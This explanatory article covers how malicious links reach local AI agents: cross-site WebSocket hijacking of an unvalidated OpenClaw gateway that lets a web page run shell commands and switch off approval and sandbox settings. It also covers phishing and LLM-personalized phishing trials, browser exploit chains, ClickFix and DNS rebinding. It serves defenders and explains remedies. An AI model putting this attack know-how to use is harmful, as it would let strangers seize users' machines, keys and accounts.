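# Malicious links as a way into AI agents: phishing, browser flaws and cross-site requests to local services

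## What a malicious link is and what an AI agent exposes on a computer

A developer runs an AI agent on a laptop, and the agent's control server listens on a port that other machines cannot reach. The developer opens a link, and a script on the page connects to that port from the browser. The server does not check which website the script came from, so the script can instruct the agent to run commands.

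A malicious link is a web address crafted so that opening it starts an attack. Such links are much older than AI agents. The worst result of a click is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands of their choice on someone else's computer over a network. This has usually required a browser flaw or a person willing to open a downloaded file. An AI agent (software in which a language model takes actions for a user, such as running commands or sending messages) makes it easier because the agent is built to run commands, so an attacker who can get an instruction to it may not need to exploit anything else.

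### The parts of an agent on a personal computer

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that many people run on their own machines, is a convenient example, and other local agents have similar parts.

The language model usually runs on the servers of a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI and has no direct access to the laptop. The agent sends it the conversation and gets back text that either answers the user or requests an action.

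The gateway, a local server that controls the agent and accepts its commands, is the program that carries out actions. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, each machine runs one gateway, which holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and other messaging services. By default it listens at the address 127.0.0.1 on port 18789. A port is a number that a computer uses to direct incoming connections to the right program. The desktop app, the command-line program and the web interface all control the agent through that port. Phones and other computers can also connect and give the agent access to their camera, screen recording or location.

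The web interface makes the browser one of the gateway's ordinary clients. OpenClaw's *Control UI* describes a small web application that the gateway serves on the same port it uses for everything else. The page presents a token or password when it connects, and it keeps the token for the browser tab's session. A gateway built this way cannot refuse all browsers, so it has to distinguish its own page from pages from other sites.

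Tools are functions a model can call to do things such as run a shell command, edit a file, fetch a web page or send a message. Agents now get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. A small program called an MCP server provides a set of tools to any agent that supports the standard. Some MCP servers run as a child process of the agent and exchange text with it directly, so they have no open port that a web page could reach. Others use HTTP, the protocol of the web, either from a remote machine or through a port on the user's own computer. Like a gateway, a local MCP server that uses HTTP must work out who is sending it requests. The tools themselves can also be a risk. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalog of attacks on AI systems, counts thousands of publicly available MCP servers and cites one that attackers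 had poisoned to steal users' private data.

Finally, an agent needs secrets: a key for the model provider, a token for each messaging service and often passwords for databases or cloud accounts. Safer places to store them exist, but MITRE notes in the same catalog that people frequently leave these credentials in plain configuration files for convenience.

Someone who controls the gateway therefore comes close to controlling the machine, because they can have the agent run shell commands with the permissions of the user account that started it. On a typical laptop, those permissions are enough to read the owner's documents, copy saved login keys and install a program that starts with the computer. A prompt that asks the user to approve risky commands might prevent this, as might a sandbox, which confines commands to a walled-off part of the system. But both are settings, and the script that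 exploited the OpenClaw flaw of early 2026 switched them off through the gateway.

In January 2026, a researcher showed how much an attacker could reach through the control interface, though without using a link. According to MITRE, the researcher searched an index of internet-connected devices and found hundreds of control pages for ClawdBot, OpenClaw's earlier name, that their owners had exposed to the public internet. A proxy misconfiguration left some of them open even though authentication was switched on. The configuration held Anthropic keys, Telegram tokens, Slack credentials and Signal linking addresses in plain text. The researcher then typed requests into the chat, and the agent ran shell commands as root, the all-powerful account on Unix-like systems. MITRE (2026), in a February investigation of OpenClaw, notes that this was root inside a container, a common kind of sandbox, so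 it did not automatically give control of the computer underneath. The container did not protect the keys, however, because they work from anywhere. Control of the gateway comes closest to control of the owner's machine when the agent runs without a sandbox on the laptop its owner uses for everything else, and is furthest from it when the agent has a separate account or its own computer.

### Addresses, origins and what a browser forbids

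The address `https://shop.example:8443/orders?item=42&sort=date` begins with a scheme (`https`), followed by a host name (`shop.example`), a port (`8443`) and a path (`/orders`). Most addresses leave out the port, and the browser then uses 443 for `https` and 80 for `http`. Everything after the question mark is the query, which here contains two parameters, each with a name and a value. The server receives them, and scripts in the page can read them too.

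Whoever writes a link chooses its query parameters, but the link opens in the browser of the person who clicks it, with that browser's logged-in accounts and from inside that person's home or office network. If a page reads one of its settings from the query parameters, a stranger can choose that setting by writing a link. The OpenClaw flaw began this way.

The scheme, host name and port make up the origin of a page and its scripts, and the path and query are not part of it.

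| First address | Second address | Same origin? |
|---|---|---|
| `https://example.com/news` | `https://example.com:443/shop?item=4` | Yes. Port 443 is the default for `https`, and the paths are irrelevant. |
| `https://example.com` | `http://example.com` | No. The schemes differ, and so do the default ports. |
| `http://localhost:18789` | `http://127.0.0.1:18789` | No. The host names differ as text, even if the same program answers at both. |

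Browsers separate sites by origin. Under the same-origin policy, a script may not read responses from another origin unless that origin allows it. Without this rule, any page could use a visitor's existing login to fetch their webmail and copy the inbox.

The same-origin policy restricts reading responses from other sites far more than sending requests to them. A page can load an image from another site or submit a form to it, and the browser sends those requests even though the page can't read the replies. A malicious page can therefore do damage by making a visitor's browser send a request that another service acts on, which is called cross-site request forgery.

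CORS (cross-origin resource sharing) lets sites share data using permission headers, which are labeled lines that accompany a web request or response. To let scripts from `https://example.com` read its reply, a server names that origin in a response header, and the browser then gives the scripts access. Before sending a request that an ordinary form could not produce, such as one that deletes a record or carries a body labeled as JSON (a standard data format), the browser sends a preliminary request called a preflight. It sends the real request only if the server's answer permits it. Simple requests, the kind a form could produce, skip this step, so CORS does not protect a local service that acts on them against forged commands, however strict its permission headers look.

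A server can check the Origin header to decide whether to accept a request. Browsers add this header to certain requests to identify the origin that made them. They include it in cross-origin requests that fall under CORS, form submissions that send data in the request body, and every request that opens a WebSocket. They generally omit it when a page only loads an image or follows a link. A script in the page cannot alter the header. When the browser has no meaningful origin to report, for example because the page is a file opened from disk, it sends `null`, so a server that accepts `null` accepts requests from pages it cannot identify.

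Origin validation is the server's check that this header names an allowed site. The server has to compare the whole origin. If `https://example.com` is allowed, a check of only the beginning would also accept `https://example.com.attacker.example`, which belongs to whoever registered `attacker.example`.

Origin validation protects against an attacker's code running in the victim's browser, because that code cannot change the Origin header the browser writes. Other programs can write anything in the header, but an attacker running one on a distant server cannot reach a port that accepts only local connections. Origin validation cannot stop hostile software already on the laptop, or anyone who can reach the port once the owner has exposed it to a network. Those cases require authentication, meaning a token or password that the caller must know. Legitimate programs such as a command-line client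 often send no Origin header, which is another reason a gateway needs both origin validation and authentication.

### The loopback address and the WebSocket

A computer uses the loopback address, usually 127.0.0.1 (also called localhost), to send traffic to itself. That traffic never leaves the machine. Other computers on the same Wi-Fi network or the internet cannot connect to a program that listens only on this address, so developers have often concluded that such a program hardly needs access controls.

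The browser runs on the same machine as the agent and executes code from every site its user visits. When a script in a page contacts 127.0.0.1, the connection comes from the user's own computer and has the same network address as one from the agent's desktop app. DNS rebinding, an older technique, also makes the private machine appear to share an origin with the attacker's page. Browser makers have started to restrict this access with Local Network Access, a rule that requires a public site to get the user's permission before contacting local addresses.

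According to OpenClaw's documentation as of October 2026, each client identifies its device when it connects, and a new device needs approval before it can proceed. For convenience, direct connections over loopback can be approved automatically. Local and remote callers must still provide the token or password, unless the owner picks a mode that turns this shared secret off, which OpenClaw advises against on public or untrusted networks. Automatic approval is reasonable if all the code running on the computer is trustworthy, but code from an open browser tab may not be, and the loopback address alone doesn't distinguish it from a trusted program.

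Most of the gateway's traffic runs over a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection between a browser and a server. An ordinary web request ends after one response. A WebSocket starts as a web request to switch protocols, and if the server accepts, the connection stays open and either side can send messages at any time. This suits an agent that reports its progress over several minutes.

The same-origin policy does not apply to WebSockets, so a script from any site can ask to open one to any host and, if the server agrees, read every reply. CORS does not apply either, and the browser sends no preflight request. The browser only adds an Origin header to the opening request, and the server must decide whether to accept the connection. If the server does not check this header, a page from another site can send it commands and read its replies, an attack known as cross-site WebSocket hijacking.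 Unlike with a forged form submission, where the attacker can cause an effect but cannot see the response, the attacker can use each reply to choose the next command.

The attack on the laptop in the opening example works because the browser can reach the private port, the same-origin policy does not cover the connection, and the server ignores the one header that would have identified the caller. Requiring a token would still block the script, unless the attacker could steal or guess it.

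### The technique in MITRE's catalog

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, keeps two catalogs of how attackers work. ATT&CK covers computer systems in general, and ATLAS covers AI systems. In both, MITRE groups techniques (what the attacker does) under tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve). The 2026.07 release of ATLAS has 16 tactics. On January 30, 2026, MITRE added the sub-technique "User Execution: Malicious Link" (AML.T0011.003) to ATLAS. It belongs to User Execution (AML.T0011), which covers attacks that rely on a user to load, run or open something unsafe. The other sub-techniques of User Execution cover unsafe model files, malicious software packages and poisoned agent tools.

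The first half of the definition describes a user who clicks a link, often after some persuasion, and ends up running the attacker's code, either because the page exploits a flaw in the browser or another application or because the user downloads and opens a file. MITRE copied this half, which does not concern AI, word for word from its *User Execution* (2020), the ATT&CK entry on malicious links. The second half concerns AI agents that do not validate origin headers. Such an agent, MITRE writes, "will accept connections from any website", which gives attackers a path into networks they could not otherwise reach. MITRE's *Malicious Link*, a page in its D3FEND catalog of defenses, still has an earlier wording. The later release tidied the grammar of the last clause without changing its meaning.

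The term "malicious link" is a little awkward because it covers two kinds of attack that exploit faults in different places. The first includes browser flaws, which the browser maker must fix, and downloaded files, which the user can decline to open. The second is a cross-site request to the agent's local server. Here the browser works as designed, the user need do nothing after the click, and the fault lies in the server. MITRE's February investigation further blurred the distinction with a one-line summary that describes links as containing "malicious packets" that run once the agent accesses them. In the OpenClaw case that prompted this summary, the link opened and the script ran in the user's browser.

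ATLAS rates the technique Demonstrated. MITRE introduced these ratings in 2025 to grade the evidence that a technique works. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines Feasible, the lowest grade, as shown to work in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means that someone has shown the technique on a realistic system, and Realized means that attackers have used it in actual incidents. User Execution and its three other children are all rated Realized. The lower rating for malicious links makes sense only for the half of the technique that concerns agents, since criminals have sent links to browser exploits and infected files for decades. For agents, the entry is based on a security researcher's one-click takeover of OpenClaw.

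ATLAS lists the technique under Execution, the tactic of getting malicious code to run. Under Initial Access, the tactic of gaining a first foothold, it lists Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078), in which a user reaches a hostile page during normal browsing or an agent fetches one for the user. The division makes sense for traditional attacks, where the message with the link gives the attacker initial access and the user's click then runs the code. In ATT&CK, MITRE's *User Execution* describes the user's action as typically following some form of phishing and often coming soon after initial access.

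With a local agent, the two moments happen at once. ATLAS divides the OpenClaw takeover into nine steps and classifies none of them as Initial Access. In the first two, the researcher writes the script and puts it on a website. ATLAS classifies the third step, the click, as Execution, but it is the first to touch the victim's machine. The click gives the attacker a first foothold, code running in a browser that can reach the gateway, so in practice the link is the way in.

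The catalog has less on defense. In February 2026 MITRE listed mitigations for the technique as "Still Under Investigation", and the 2026.07 release still links none to it directly. Five apply to the parent technique: restricting which code libraries a program may load, checking signatures on AI files, scanning for vulnerabilities, training users, and keeping an inventory of the components in an AI system. Scanning could catch a known flaw in an installed agent. Training is the only one meant to keep users from clicking the link, but a trained user would have had little to notice in the OpenClaw case, where the researcher used an inconspicuous website and the attack took milliseconds. The five do not include having the server validate the Origin header, which is the remedy implied by the technique's definition.

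## From a click to running code: phishing, browser flaws and malicious files

After someone clicks a malicious link, the page that opens usually still has to trick them into giving up a password, get past the browser's defenses or persuade them to run a program. Criminals go after passwords far more often than anything else, although stealing a password doesn't by itself run code on the victim's computer.

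### Phishing

Phishing begins with a message that gives someone a reason to open a link. Microsoft (2026) counted about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026 and found that 78% of email threats relied on links. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) gives 7.6 billion for the second quarter. Attackers also put the address in a QR code, usually inside an attached document. Filters that scan text can miss it, and the recipient opens the page on a phone that the employer may not manage. Attackers use calendar invitations too, because some mail systems add the event and its link to the calendar before the recipient has opened anything.

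A campaign on March 17, 2026 is typical of what happens next. The attackers sent more than 1.5 million nearly empty messages to over 179,000 organizations, with subject lines about payments or documents to sign. Each message had a web page attached. Opening it sent the browser to a staging page that screened visitors, then to a page with a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs), and finally to a fake sign-in page. The CAPTCHA helps the attackers because it may stop automated scanners from reaching the fake page, and it looks to a person like a routine security check.

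The simplest fake sign-in page saves the password. Many accounts also require a one-time code, so attackers now often run a page that relays everything between the victim and the real site. The victim types a password and a code, the relay passes both on, and the real site responds with a session token, a value that keeps the browser signed in. The relay keeps a copy of the token, which the attacker can use without needing another code. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* describes a campaign of this kind that targeted tens of thousands of users, mostly in the United States, with fake code-of-conduct notices.

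Criminals can rent the tools for this. Tycoon2FA, a leading rental service, accounted for an average of 15.1 million messages a month in the second half of 2025. Microsoft, Europol and industry partners disrupted it in March 2026, and by June its monthly volume had fallen to 1.2 million, by Microsoft's count. No single service replaced it at that scale, but total phishing volume fell by less than a tenth between the first and second quarters of 2026.

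Passkeys are a better defense against relays than one-time codes. A passkey is a cryptographic key that the browser ties to the domain that created it, so the browser will not use it on a lookalike domain, even if the page has fooled the user. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026) lists passkeys and other phishing-resistant sign-in methods among the best safeguards.

Some attacks don't use a fake page. The link can open a genuine Google or Microsoft page that asks the user to let an app read their mail or files. If the user agrees, the provider gives the attacker's app its own token, which may keep working after a password change. In device-code phishing, the attacker starts signing in on their own device, receives a short code and persuades the victim to enter it on the provider's real site, which signs the attacker's device in to the victim's account. Passkeys do not reliably stop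 either attack, because the victim is on the real site. Microsoft saw early signs of device-code phishing in the first quarter of 2026, though not yet on the scale of the other methods.

None of this runs code on the victim's computer. In the second quarter, 94–96% of the attacks that Microsoft classed as carrying a malicious payload tried to steal credentials, and only 4–6% delivered malware. An attacker can turn a stolen account into remote code execution if the account controls a machine, for example through remote desktop or a code repository whose build server runs whatever people submit. Otherwise, the attacker can use the account to send a malicious file to colleagues who trust its owner.

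### How often people click

The best evidence on phishing training comes from a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,789 employees who received simulated phishing emails in eight monthly rounds during 2023. The hospital's security team randomly divided them into five groups of roughly 3,950. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page, while people in the control group saw only an error message.

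Training lowered the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered much more. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, and 30.8% clicked on one about a change to vacation policy. Training seemed to help most with emails that few people clicked on anyway. About 1% of people in the trained groups clicked on a warning about a login problem, compared with 3.4% of the control group. On the vacation message, 30–32% of every group clicked. By the end of the eight rounds, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

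One reason for the small effect is that employees received training only if they clicked, so most received none in any given month. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users finished the material. People who completed the interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing message, but they may have been more careful to begin with. A separate annual security course made no detectable difference, however recently an employee had taken it.

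The trial covered a single employer, whose staff knew that such exercises took place. The security team made sure mail filters let the messages through, so the click rates apply only to phishing emails that reach an inbox and don't measure how many do.

Other work is more favorable to training. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that the share of employees who fell for simulated attacks dropped from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter of a year-long program. It acknowledges that its design did not remove every confounding factor. The hospital results are a reason for caution about any such trend, since switching from a vacation message to a password message would produce a much larger drop even if no one had learned anything.

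Even a very low click rate gives an organization little protection. If an attacker sends the hospital's least effective message to 200 people, and each independently has a 1.8% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.982²⁰⁰, or about 97%.

People who click a phishing link do not always give up a password. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a large American university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.5% of the emails, but in campaigns with a form to fill in, they submitted credentials only 3.0% of the time. Click rates therefore overstate how often password phishing succeeds, and are a better guide to attacks that need only an open page.

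### Messages written by language models

Language models make it easy to write a different phishing message for each person. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested this on 7,741 employees of a German university in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026). Their software searched the web for each email address, used one model to summarize up to five pages into a profile, and used another to write an email to match. They used only small open models that ran on a single graphics processor.

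| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized, written by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized, written by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The paper itself gives 10.0% for the model-written personalized emails, which is the share of emails sent. The rates here all use delivered emails.)

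Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization almost tripled the click rate, but the true gain was probably closer to double. Only people who had public information online could get personalized emails, while most of the generic emails went to people who had none. When the researchers sent generic emails to smaller groups with public information, 3.3–7.6% clicked.

Cost and time may matter more than the exact ratio. Producing 4,010 personalized emails took about 50 hours of computing and cost roughly $120, or three cents each. The researcher who wrote the manual emails spent seven minutes on each one, nearly 12 hours for 100 people. The manual emails had a much higher click rate, which is uncertain because only 99 people received them, but it suggests that the small models left considerable room for improvement. The university had warned staff a week before the emails began, which probably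 lowered all the rates.

An earlier and much smaller trial found far higher rates. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 people into four groups. Click rates were 12% for the control emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated ones and 56% for automated ones that a person could revise. Each group had only about 25 people, so one person's click changes a group's rate by about four points. A 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, had already reported the same numbers, so they apply to the models of 2024. SC Media's account of Microsoft's 2025 *Digital Defense Report* also gives the 54% and 12% figures, but they most likely come from the same trial and don't confirm it independently.

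More personal detail does not always help the attacker. In the German trial, people with the longest profiles clicked least, at 6.3%, against 12.7% for those with the shortest. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and stray from the facts that would have made the email convincing. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to rate emails that a model had written using four levels of detail about their jobs. Participants' odds of choosing to open the link rose by 28% with each level, but they became suspicious when a detail was wrong or did not fit how their workplace operates. They knew the emails were simulated phishing, so their answers show what people find plausible, not how often they would click in a busy inbox.

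### Browser flaws

A browser exploit needs no password and no further action from the visitor. The page does its work as soon as it loads.

The usual target is the script engine, the part of the browser that runs the code in web pages (V8 in Chrome). For speed, the engine translates scripts into machine instructions while the page is open and leaves out safety checks that appear unnecessary. If a missing check was needed, a script may be able to read or write past the end of a list, in memory that belongs to something else. This is called an out-of-bounds error. A related mistake, use-after-free, occurs when the browser keeps using memory it has released, which a script can fill with its own data.

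An attacker turns such an error into running code in stages. A script first arranges the browser's memory so that something useful sits next to the faulty object. It then triggers the error and reads neighboring memory to find code and data, which modern systems place at random addresses. Finally, it overwrites a value that determines which instruction the processor runs next, so the processor jumps to the attacker's code. SC Media's *Google releases emergency update for fifth Chrome zero-day exploited in the wild* (2026) describes a V8 flaw that attackers could use both to get around the random addresses and to run code.

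At this point the code is still inside the browser's sandbox. Chrome runs web pages in separate processes with very few permissions. A page's process cannot open the user's documents or start a program, and it has to send requests to a more privileged part of the browser for almost everything it needs. To take over the computer, the attacker needs another flaw, either in one of the components that handle those requests or in the operating system.

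*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) describes several such chains from Google's investigations. In one, attackers combined a flaw in the process that displays web pages with one in the software for Mali graphics chips and one in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Another flaw let a compromised page process on Windows send Chrome a special value that Chrome failed to check, which gave the process enough access to inject code into a more privileged one. All the sandbox escapes that Google examined from 2025 relied on the operating system or the hardware's software, and none on a general weakness in the browser's sandbox.

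These attacks need several flaws at once, which makes them expensive and therefore rare. Charrier and colleagues at Google counted 90 zero-days in 2025, meaning flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was available. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of them, a historical low. The researchers take this as a sign that stronger browser defenses are working, but add that attackers have also become better at hiding. Companies that sell spyware to governments remained interested in browsers and phones. For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to these companies than to traditional state espionage groups.

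Google had patched seven exploited zero-days in Chrome in 2026 by September 9, according to Help Net Security's *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026). The Hacker News' *New Chrome Zero-Day (CVE-2026-2441) Under Active Attack* (2026) gives eight for all of 2025, but that count includes flaws that had only been demonstrated. The numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they don't indicate that the problem is going away.

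### Patch delay and copies of Chromium

Google fixed the first of the two Chrome flaws that these outlets describe, the February one, within days of a researcher reporting it on February 11. Another researcher reported the September flaw on August 6, and the fix came about a month later. Both flaws let attackers run code, but only inside Chrome's sandbox.

Chrome downloads security fixes automatically, but they take effect only when the user restarts the browser. In the meantime, the patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Google therefore withholds the details of a flaw until most users have updated.

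Other products get the fix later than Chrome. Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi are all based on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and The Hacker News advised their users in February to install the fix when each maker released it. Many desktop programs also contain a copy of Chromium, including the AI code editors derived from Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. Updating Chrome does not update these copies. If an editor's maker is six months behind on Chromium updates, the editor still contains every Chromium flaw that Google fixed in those six months, and attackers can look up many of them.

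The risk depends on what the program displays. A hostile page has little opportunity to attack an editor that shows only its own interface, but much more if the editor has a built-in browser or previews outside content. Agents that browse the web raise the same concern. They often use a separate copy of Chromium that came with an automation library and is updated only when someone updates the library. The owner may never see this browser's window or a reminder to restart it.

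AI is likely to make these delays more dangerous. In March 2026, Charrier and colleagues predicted that attackers would use AI to find flaws and develop exploits faster, and that defenders would use AI agents to find and patch flaws first. According to Microsoft's 2026 report, AI is already shortening the time attacks take. Faster discovery helps Chrome's users only if the fixes reach them quickly. Attackers can also use each published fix as a clue to a flaw that remains open in outdated copies of Chromium.

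### Malicious files and pasted commands

A link can also lead to a file. Browsers save downloads without running them, so the attacker still needs the user to act, usually by opening the file. On Windows and macOS, the browser labels the file as coming from the internet, and when the user opens it, the operating system may warn them or refuse to run it. Microsoft calls the Windows label the Mark of the Web and notes that attackers commonly pack files into ZIP archives to get around it.

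In June 2026, Microsoft observed a campaign that sent such a file to more than 107,000 users at nearly 19,000 organizations. The email appeared to come from an internal department and told employees to download a meeting summary. It carried a calendar invitation and an attached email that posed as a recording of a Teams meeting. The later steps included a redirect through Microsoft's own authentication system and ended in a batch file, a list of commands that Windows runs when someone opens it. Each step gave the recipient another chance to stop, but also made it harder for a scanner to connect the harmless-looking email with the batch file.

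Some files need less cooperation from the user because they exploit the program that opens them. In July 2025, according to Charrier and colleagues, a criminal group distributed malware through a previously unknown flaw in WinRAR, which opens compressed archives. The same researchers analyzed malicious images that attackers had apparently sent to Samsung phones over WhatsApp. If the sender was a stranger, the recipient had to tap the image to download it. A Samsung system service then scanned the phone's pictures automatically, and a single flaw in that service gave the attacker access to all of the phone's images and videos.

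In a ClickFix attack, the user is tricked into running a command rather than opening a malicious file. A web page shows a fake CAPTCHA or error message and copies the command to the clipboard. It then tells the visitor to open the system's command window, paste the command and press Enter, supposedly to prove they are human or fix a fault. The command usually downloads and runs the attacker's program.

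The trick gets past several defenses. The browser only copies some text, which is routine on ordinary pages. The operating system receives a command entered by the computer's owner. Browsers and mail programs add the warning label to downloads, but command-line tools that fetch files generally do not, so the program may arrive without it. Microsoft's 2025 *Digital Defense Report* ranked ClickFix as the most common method of initial access, according to SC Media, and the 2026 edition still lists it among the main ways attackers exploit people.

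AI agents are good bait for ClickFix because users often install genuine developer tools, including many agents, by pasting a command from the tool's website into a terminal. The same instruction on a fake page for a popular agent can therefore seem normal, when elsewhere it would raise suspicion. Checking the site's address is the visitor's best protection, since even an experienced developer may not read the whole script that a one-line command downloads. Malware can also easily pass as an agent, because users expect a real one to request passwords, keys and access to files. Agents that browse for their users can also encounter deceptive pages of this kind.

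### What each route demands

| Route | What the attacker needs | What the victim does after the click | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | A convincing message and a fake page, or a rented service | Enters a password and code, or approves access | An account, but usually no code on the computer |
| Browser flaw | A working exploit, and usually another flaw to leave the sandbox | Nothing | Code on the computer, if the whole chain works |
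| Malicious file | A program that gets past filters and warnings | Opens the file | Code with the user's permissions |
| ClickFix | A persuasive page and a command | Pastes the command and runs it | Code with the user's permissions |

Attackers can do less technical work by asking more of the victim. Browser exploits ask little of the victim but are expensive, which helps explain why spyware companies and governments use them against selected people. ClickFix needs no software flaw, but it requires visitors to run a command, and many will balk at that.

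The most common route depends on whose cases are counted. In its 2025 ranking, Microsoft put ClickFix first. Charrier and colleagues report that exploited flaws were the leading way in among the intrusions investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, ahead of phishing and stolen credentials. The Mandiant figure is weak evidence about browsers because it includes attacks on servers and network equipment, which require no click.

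If a local agent accepts connections from any website, an attacker doesn't need to exploit the browser or persuade the user to do anything after clicking, because the browser's sandbox lets ordinary scripts make network connections. The click rates from the phishing trials would then apply almost directly, but only among people running a vulnerable agent when they click.

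## Before AI agents: how web pages came to reach private machines, 2007 to 2024

Web pages could reach private machines long before people ran AI agents on them. In 2006, a Firefox user reported to Mozilla that public websites had attacked a router on the user's network. Mozilla's developers disagreed about whether this was a vulnerability or a feature request, and whether it was specific to Firefox. Lumelsky (2024) found in *0.0.0.0 Day* that the report was still open 18 years later.

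### Why a firewall does not help

A firewall at the edge of a home or office network blocks connections that start outside the network. So that people inside can browse the web, it lets them open connections to outside servers and receive the replies. A malicious page arrives in one of those replies. If its script contacts a printer or an internal web server, the request travels between two machines on the network and never crosses the firewall.

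Firewall software on the computer itself may not help either, because it often ignores traffic the computer sends to itself, as Jackson, Barth and colleagues (2009) point out in *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks*. They add that internal machines tend to be easy targets because administrators patch them later than public servers, many printers accept jobs from anyone on the network, and people often leave the default password on a home router.

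### Cross-site request forgery

Cross-site request forgery works when the request itself does something, such as changing a setting, because the attacker then does not need the reply.

Barth, Jackson and Mitchell (2008), in *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, give the example of a flaw in Gmail in 2007. If a Gmail user visited a malicious page, the page could have the browser submit a request to create a mail filter. The browser attached the user's login cookie, a value that identifies a signed-in user, so Gmail treated the request as the user's own. The new filter could forward all the user's mail to the attacker, who never needed to see Gmail's reply. (The paper describes a man who reportedly lost his domain name this way, but notes that he later repudiated the story.)

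An attack on a private machine may not need a cookie. If a router accepts commands from any computer in the house, a request from a browser on one of those computers is enough.

Websites had three main defenses at the time. The most common was a secret token, a random value that the site puts in its own pages and checks for in each request. The same-origin policy stops pages from other sites from reading the token, so they can't include it in a forged request. Barth and colleagues found that developers often got the details wrong. One protection tool, NoForge, added the token to every link on a page, which leaked it to any other sites the page linked to.

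A site could also require a custom header on requests. Browsers do not let a page add one to a request to another site unless that site allows it, so the header is evidence that the request came from the site's own page.

The third defense was to check the Referer header (the misspelling is part of the standard), which gives the address of the page a request came from. This is simple, but the header is sometimes missing. Rejecting requests without it turns away some legitimate users, while accepting them leaves the site unprotected, because an attacker can make the browser leave the header out. Facebook's login form had this weakness.

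To measure how often requests arrive without a Referer header, Barth and colleagues bought 283,945 ad displays on two advertising networks in April 2008, for $100 per network. Each ad made the browser send requests to the researchers' servers. The header was missing from roughly 3–11% of requests over unencrypted HTTP, but only 0.05–0.22% over HTTPS. When it was missing, scripts in the ads could usually still read the referring address, so network equipment had probably removed the header after the browser sent it. Most such equipment cannot alter encrypted traffic, which explains the lower rate over HTTPS.

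The likely motive was privacy, since a Referer header can contain a whole address, including someone's search terms or the name of a confidential internal page. Barth and colleagues therefore proposed the Origin header, which leaves out the path and query. Browsers would send it only with POST requests, the kind that forms use to submit data.

The server should make changes only in response to POST requests, and reject any whose Origin header has an unwanted value, including `null`. An attacker's page could make the browser leave out the Referer header, but not the Origin header. Barth and colleagues added the Origin header to WebKit, the engine behind Safari, with only eight lines of code, and checked it on a server with three lines of firewall rules.

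They had also used the ads to test a header named Origin, which was missing from less than 0.05% of unencrypted POST requests. That is encouraging, though the rate may have been low partly because the header was new and nobody had a reason to block it yet. The group drafting the rules for cross-site requests that became CORS adopted the name, and Barth (2009) submitted the header as a draft internet standard in *The HTTP Origin Header*.

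### DNS rebinding

An origin contains a host name, but computers connect to each other by numeric address, so the Domain Name System (DNS) translates the name into an address. The owner of a domain decides which address its name points to and can change it at any time. In a DNS rebinding attack, the owner changes the address while the victim has a page from that domain open.

Suppose a private web server listens at 192.168.1.20 on port 8080, and the attacker has a public server at 203.0.113.5.

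1. The victim opens `http://attacker.example:8080`. The browser looks up `attacker.example`, and the attacker's DNS server answers 203.0.113.5, adding that the answer is valid for only a moment.
2. The browser loads the page from 203.0.113.5. A script in the page waits for the answer to expire and then requests something else from `attacker.example:8080`.
3. The browser looks up the name again. This time, the attacker's DNS server answers 192.168.1.20.
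4. The browser connects to the private server and gives its reply to the script.

The scheme, host name and port stay the same throughout, so the browser treats the attacker's server and the private server as a single origin. The same-origin policy therefore lets the attacker's script read the private server's replies, which it could not do with a forged cross-site request. The attacker doesn't need to break into a DNS server. Digitally signing DNS answers does not prevent this attack, because the attacker owns the domain and can legitimately sign both answers.

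Researchers demonstrated the first attack of this kind in 1996, against Java, which then ran small programs inside web pages. Browser makers responded with pinning, in which the browser keeps using the first address for a while even after the DNS answer has expired. Jackson and colleagues showed why pinning no longer worked. Internet Explorer 7 pinned an address for 30 minutes, but if DNS had supplied two addresses and the first stopped responding, the browser switched to the other within one second. Plug-ins such as Java and Flash also looked up addresses separately, so an attacker could get the browser to pin one address and a plug-in to pin another. Strict pinning can also block access to legitimate sites that change addresses when a server fails.

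The researchers tested the attack with a Flash ad on three nights in April 2007, spending $10 a night. They counted 50,951 displays of the ad. On 60% of them, the ad used the viewer's browser to fetch a document from a target server in the researchers' laboratory, without the viewer clicking on anything. The median display lasted 32 seconds, and a quarter lasted more than four minutes. At these rates, an attacker could borrow 100,000 internet addresses for less than $100. The experiment did not touch any viewer's private machines, so it did not show how many viewers had vulnerable ones.

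Adobe and Sun changed their Flash and Java plug-ins in response. This blocked the most powerful versions of the attack, in which a page could send any kind of network traffic, but the basic version described above still worked.

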